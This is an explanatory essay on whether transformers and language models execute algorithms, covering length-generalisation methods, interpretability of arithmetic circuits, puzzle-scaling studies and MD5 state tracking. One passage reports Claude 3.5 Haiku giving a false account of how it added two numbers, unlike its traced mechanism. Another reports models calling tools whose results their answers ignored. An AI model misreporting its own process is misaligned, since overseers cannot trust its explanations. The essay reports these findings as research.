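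Longer computations are difficult because the network has to find its place and look up the latest value of something that has changed many times. Kraus and colleagues give each storage location a unique marker, which explains why index marks help with addition, and record changes instead of values. Suppose a bit starts at 0 and the record shows two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. Comparing those counts gives the current value, 1, so the network doesn't have to search for the latest entry. They proved that, with an unlimited supply of markers, the guarantee extends to every computation a Turing machine can perform. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch on written steps failed on longer parity, logic and reordering problems, and the new formats improved the results.

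### Numbering digits by column

Index marks make the text longer. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish, Bansal and colleagues avoid this by putting the same information into the position encoding, which represents where each token is. They number the digits within each number, starting from the ones digit, so all digits in the same column get the same code. During training, the numbering starts at a random point between 1 and 100, which lets the network learn codes for columns that its short training sums don't have.

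The transformers were trained on reversed numbers of up to 20 digits and tested on longer sums, with up to 100 digits per number. A standard transformer with the new encoding averaged 92.9% accuracy on these longer sums. Feeding the input into every layer again and reusing some of the layers raised this to 99.1%. The encoding lines up the columns for the network, which still has to learn how to add and carry.

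The new encoding helps less when lining up columns isn't the main difficulty. In one test, networks were trained to sort lists of up to 10 numbers, each with up to 10 digits. When the numbers had up to 30 digits, networks using the new encoding were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for those using a general-purpose encoding. When the lists had up to 30 numbers instead, the new encoding did worse than the general-purpose one, scoring 10% against 21%.

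### Repeating one block

A looped transformer isn't limited to a fixed number of layers, because it can pass its output back through the same block as many times as needed. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) extended the program-length idea to tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve if it runs $T(n)$ times on an input of length $n$. For parity, each run combines one more bit with the answer so far. Starting from the right of 1101, the answer goes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that the number of 1s is odd.

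A looped transformer trained on inputs of fewer than 20 bits, with only final answers as labels, was almost perfect on inputs of more than 40. Looped transformers also did almost perfectly on copying with repeats and on binary addition in the usual order, at lengths where standard transformers failed. The network must reach the right answer after few passes through its repeated block on short inputs and after more passes on longer ones, which pushes the block to learn a step it can reuse.

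The designers supplied the loop and, during training, the right number of passes for each example. They also supplied that number in the main tests, although choosing the pass with the highest-confidence output worked well too. Determining when to stop can be a substantial part of an algorithm, so these networks had less to learn than one might assume from the lack of step labels.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines how looped transformers follow chains of relations between entities. One type, trained on chains of up to 12 links, reused the same circuit on longer ones. Replacing an internal state at the fourteenth link of a 20-link chain cut accuracy on that link to 9.4%, so the answer depended on that state. This is better evidence that the model repeats a step than accuracy on long chains alone.

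A looped network with more structure built in can be exact. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a block with 280 adjustable numbers that simplifies a logical expression by one level per pass. For example, it turns "(1 and 0) or 1" into "0 or 1" and then into 1. After training on expressions with one or two levels, the block could evaluate expressions of any length without error.

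### Training on the network's own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, kept the architecture the same and changed the training data in rounds. A transformer that can add 16-digit numbers can often add 17-digit ones, so in each round the model answers 50,000 slightly longer problems, trains on its own answers, and moves on to the next length. The table shows how far this method got on each task with the filtering that task needed.

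| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Accurate up to | Filter on the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying | 10 symbols | over 120 symbols | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | about 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and voting |
| Paths through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Voting |

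Without a filter, the harder tasks went wrong because each round trained on the previous round's mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds, and accuracy on six-digit by six-digit multiplication was only 13.7% after seven. Wrong answers were often too short, so the length filter removed answers much shorter than the longest in their batch. Voting used the differences between networks trained with different random seeds. On five-digit by six-digit multiplication, five networks averaged 31% accuracy, but when at least four agreed, their shared answer was right 93.3% of the time.

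The method orders the problems by difficulty and, for multiplication, supplies the form of the written steps. It doesn't supply a loop or line up the digits. But in each round, the network has to generalise by only one more digit. By the time it adds 100-digit numbers, it has already practised on sums almost as long, so its success doesn't show that it learned a rule for any length from the original 16-digit examples.

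## Do large language models execute algorithms or match patterns?

Most of the transformers described so far were trained on a single task. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text and can add numbers in more than one way. Given "36 + 59", it may output 95 immediately, doing the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. It may write out the column addition first, so that each new token can draw on the earlier ones. Or it may write a one-line program for a computer to run. A finding about one of these methods may not hold for the others.

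### Adding in a single pass

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied one-pass arithmetic in four models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3). They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers, including the answer, small enough to be single tokens. To find the parts that matter, they swapped in internal values from other problems and measured how the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network build up the answer. In the smaller Llama model, this circuit recovered 96% of the full model's performance when they replaced everything else with average values. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those later layers were enough.

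Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. No single neuron identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them each raise its score slightly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

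Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, brought accuracy close to zero. A shortage of matching neurons didn't explain the mistakes the models made with no neurons switched off. Problems that the smaller Llama model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons supported the right answer less strongly.

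Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They too studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, but started from how the models represent numbers. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the three models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. In all three, the hidden values for a number $a$ roughly follow

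$$h_a = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big]^\top$$

where $C$ is a grid of fitted weights. The formula places each number on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the hidden values at that number with the values the formula gives for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, almost as much as copying in the model's real hidden values for the right number (8.34). A formula with the same number of terms but made of powers of $a$ raised the score by only 3.09.

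GPT-J also represents the sum as a helix. Attention heads bring the helices of the two numbers to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the Clock, the method that Nanda and colleagues described in small networks, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. In the small networks, the Clock and the Pizza both end with the position of the sum and differ only in how they compute it, so the evidence that GPT-J represents numbers on circles is stronger than the evidence that it adds them with the Clock.

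A third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million artificial units, called features, that are easier to interpret, and traced which features influence which. The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and looks up that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

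When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the trace for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process. The false account shows that asking a model about its method is an unreliable way to learn what it did.

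The last-digit feature also works outside plain sums. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to the year before the journal's founding gives the year of publication, 1995. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year to 1998. A stored answer to one particular sum couldn't do this. However, the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried, and its artificial features only approximate the original model.

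### Do these accounts conflict?

Only one of the first two studies found an algorithm, probably because they describe the same computation at different levels. A difference between models can't explain it, because two of the models appear in both studies. The table shows how well some possible answers to 36 + 59 match 95 on each of the four circles, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 means the answer is on the opposite side of the circle. The table gives all the circles equal weight, but a real model might not.

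| Possible answer | Every 2 | Every 5 | Every 10 | Every 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 or 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The largest circle separates 95 from 85 but barely separates 95 from 94. The small circles depend only on the last digit, so they separate 95 from 94 but not from 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly divides the work between estimating the sum and finding its last digit. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 counts as a simple rule in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, and it also marks one point on the circle that repeats every 10.

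Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found direct evidence for this link between neurons and circles. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same base-10 circles as in ordinary sums, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it also represents the months on a circle of twelve, where it could find the answer by going halfway round.

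A set of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, does much of the adding. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On each circle, every neuron in the group contributes an arrow, and the arrows add up to one that points at the sum. Turning off all 28 cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while turning off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even. Turning off those two moved probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, as one would expect from the second row of the table.

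Feucht and colleagues also copied the internal sum from one kind of question to another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied the month question's internal sum into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. The largest circle repeats every 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Counting answers that were off by 100 in this way, the model output the predicted number in more than 60% of cases.

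Geiger and colleagues require this kind of intervention before they accept that a network implements an algorithm. The intervention also revealed where errors arise. For questions such as "twenty months after October", the model often computed the sum, 30, correctly but then converted it to the wrong month.

The account still has gaps. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model converts 14 to February, and studied this mechanism in only one model. To change the sum by directly moving its position on the circles, they had to make the circles much larger than normal. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a general account of the same work, calls the explanation compelling but incomplete. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training of the same model sharpened its existing base-10 circles.

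For addition, then, "bag of heuristics" understates how well the rules fit together, since one short formula describes what they jointly compute. The phrase may suit other operations better. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size on multiplication by 1.5 and on division. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, roughly 45% of the neurons that matter for one operation matter only for that operation.

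A method based on circles can also be inexact. GPT-J gets about a fifth of these small sums wrong, even though the positions on the circles and the line would identify every answer if the model computed them precisely enough. The studies of open models used numbers that fit in a single token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models which read numbers digit by digit may work differently, because the methods people use depend on separating the digits.

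### Puzzles that take hundreds of moves

A single pass through a language model is too short for a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, get round this by writing out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested the limits of this approach by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini four puzzles that can be made steadily larger.

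In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, a row of red and blue pieces must swap sides by sliding or jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. A program checked every move. On each puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size.

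| Puzzle | Size at which most models began to fail completely | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 pieces of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, so the number of moves doesn't determine the difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that few were therefore in the training data. If so, the models' success depended on similar puzzles in the training data as well as on the procedure. The models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limit.

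In the experiment most relevant to this question, the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. The usual algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi is recursive: to move eight disks, move the top seven to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the seven on top of it. Each seven-disk move is split in the same way. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as they had without the algorithm, both on this puzzle and on the less well-known Checker Jumping.

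The errors don't look like occasional slips in an otherwise correct procedure either. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, the first mistake would tend to come at the same point regardless of the number of disks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, and made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks.

### Was the test at fault?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the experiments had measured the limits of the test. One of its objections, which is beyond dispute, was that the original experiments counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution if the boat holds three people. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger puzzles but pointed out that most failures began at three pairs, where a solution exists.

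Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. But the failures began at eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and proposed that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. As evidence, he cited outputs in which a model stopped with a remark about not making the answer too long.

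This can't explain most of the failures that Shojaee and colleagues describe, because those contain an illegal move long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255. Random sampling of tokens wasn't the main cause either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with the usual random sampling, but none when it always output the most likely token.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid the length limit, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving disks back and forth endlessly. Length limits therefore weren't the whole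 problem, although starting mid-solution may add a difficulty, because the solver has to work out from the position which part of the recursion comes next.

On River Crossing, the results changed completely. With a boat that holds four people, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take almost 200 crossings. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat that holds three. This is likely because the larger boat lets the model solve a puzzle of any size by repeatedly sending two pairs across and bringing one back, while the smaller boat requires a search for a rare sequence of safe moves. So the model could repeat a short rule over many moves, at least where a wrong move was easy to avoid.

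Newer models have replaced all of these, so the sizes at which they failed are now only of historical interest. The experiments remain useful because they distinguish finding a procedure from carrying it out.

### 196 dependent steps

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, designed a purer test of whether a model can carry out a procedure. They had gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a function that turns a message into a 128-bit code called a digest. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers and scrambles them over 64 rounds. In each round, the model had to call three software tools in order, pass them the right numbers, and then rotate the four numbers into new positions. The whole computation takes 196 calls, including the setup and the final steps.

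Shortcuts are very unlikely to work on this task. MD5 is designed so that any change to its input changes its output unpredictably, so there is no approximate path like the one for 36 + 59, and the researchers used messages whose digests the model was unlikely to have memorised. A correct digest is therefore strong evidence that the model passed the right numbers from call to call, whereas in most tasks a correct answer is much weaker evidence about the steps.

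On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted development runs, produced no digest, so the success rate over all 105 runs was 20%. If all calls were equally reliable and independent, a 62% success rate would require each call to be 99.75% reliable, and a 20% rate would require 99.2%. The same model never succeeded on another provider's servers, so the software around a model can matter as much as its weights.

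Some calls were less reliable than others. The most common new mistake was in rotating the four numbers. In seven of the longer runs, the model went straight from round 39 to round 48. A program with a loop counter wouldn't do this, and neither would a process that makes random slips. The model evidently followed the procedure for long stretches without anything as dependable as a loop.

The experiment is also evidence about whether written steps cause the final answer. Earlier results in *Faith and Fate* suggested that they might not, because GPT-3 often gave correct products after incorrect working. In the MD5 runs, however, one wrong number made the later numbers wrong too, so the model was using the numbers it had passed on. Its private reasoning also mattered, since success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the earlier reasoning from its context.

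But moving the same words from the reasoning channel into the visible text also made the model fail, usually within the first 24 calls. If the model needed only the information in those words, their location shouldn't have mattered. It may have failed because it was trained with its reasoning in that channel and worked badly with any other layout. When removing text causes failure, that shows the model depends on the text in some way. A narrower test is needed to show whether a particular written step affects the answer, such as changing one number in the reasoning and checking whether the result changes to match.

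In their hardest version, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with more copies of the model. Three copies did each calculation, and the majority answer was used. The copies sometimes subtracted the wrong multiple of $2^{32}$, but voting removed most of these errors. Most failed runs still came from the main model passing on the wrong numbers, so this model found it harder to keep track of a long procedure than to do the arithmetic within it.

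Length also affects performance on tasks other than hashing. *LEAD* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy falls quickly on long procedures even when each step is simple, and that splitting up the task is necessary for stable results. Newer models also do worse on longer chains in *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where they write code for 3D scenes in which each stage must trigger the next. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short chains, though the decline was much smaller when it worked through a coding tool. But these models had to design the scenes themselves, so their errors may have come from the design rather than from following a known procedure.

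### When a computer carries out the steps

Lawsen changed the form of the answer by asking several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. That solution has 32,767 moves and would take more than 300,000 tokens to write out. The models produced correct programs with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

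Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that we can't learn anything about a model's own reasoning from a right answer it got with a tool. They compare using a tool here to a student wanting to use software in an integration exam. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's claim that the programs prove the models' reasoning is intact, since a model could reproduce a well-known program from memory. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore tools, because someone who needs the 32,767 moves has no reason to care whether the model could have listed them itself.

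Using a program also makes the method easier to check, because the computer carries out the algorithm exactly and anyone can read the code, run it on new inputs or prove that it is correct. Neither a single pass nor written working offers this. However, the code can't show whether the model's final answer came from running it.

Models sometimes call tools without using the results. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that can crop or zoom into pictures while answering questions. In many runs, a model called a tool but its answer didn't depend on what the tool returned, and a minority of runs accounted for most of the overall gain in accuracy. This is only an analogy for models that run programs, because a number that a program has just printed is harder to ignore than a cropped picture. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised final accuracy by up to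 19.3 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning became shallower, and it became less coherent as they used tools more often.

### Why a famous proof doesn't settle the question

Language models could achieve more than their failures in 2025 suggested. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", published the same month, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct after several independent checks.

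We can know that a line of the proof is correct without knowing how Claude arrived at it. The checker examines only the lines, and it would accept the same ones whether they came from a systematic search, a pattern adapted from older proofs or a long series of guesses.

Checking also helps to explain how a model can contribute to such a proof and still go wrong in a long calculation by hand. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Without any checks, its chance of getting 196 steps right is about one in a billion. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model gets up to five independent attempts at each, the chance rises to 99.8%, even though the model is no more reliable on a single attempt. Real proofs aren't chains of equally hard steps, but the calculation shows why success with a checker is poor evidence of reliable execution without one.

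Success on a hard problem also doesn't show how a model handles an easy one. A model that can help prove a famous theorem might still add 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, or by some method that nobody has described. To find out, researchers would have to trace that calculation inside that model and change its intermediate values, as Feucht and colleagues did with the months.
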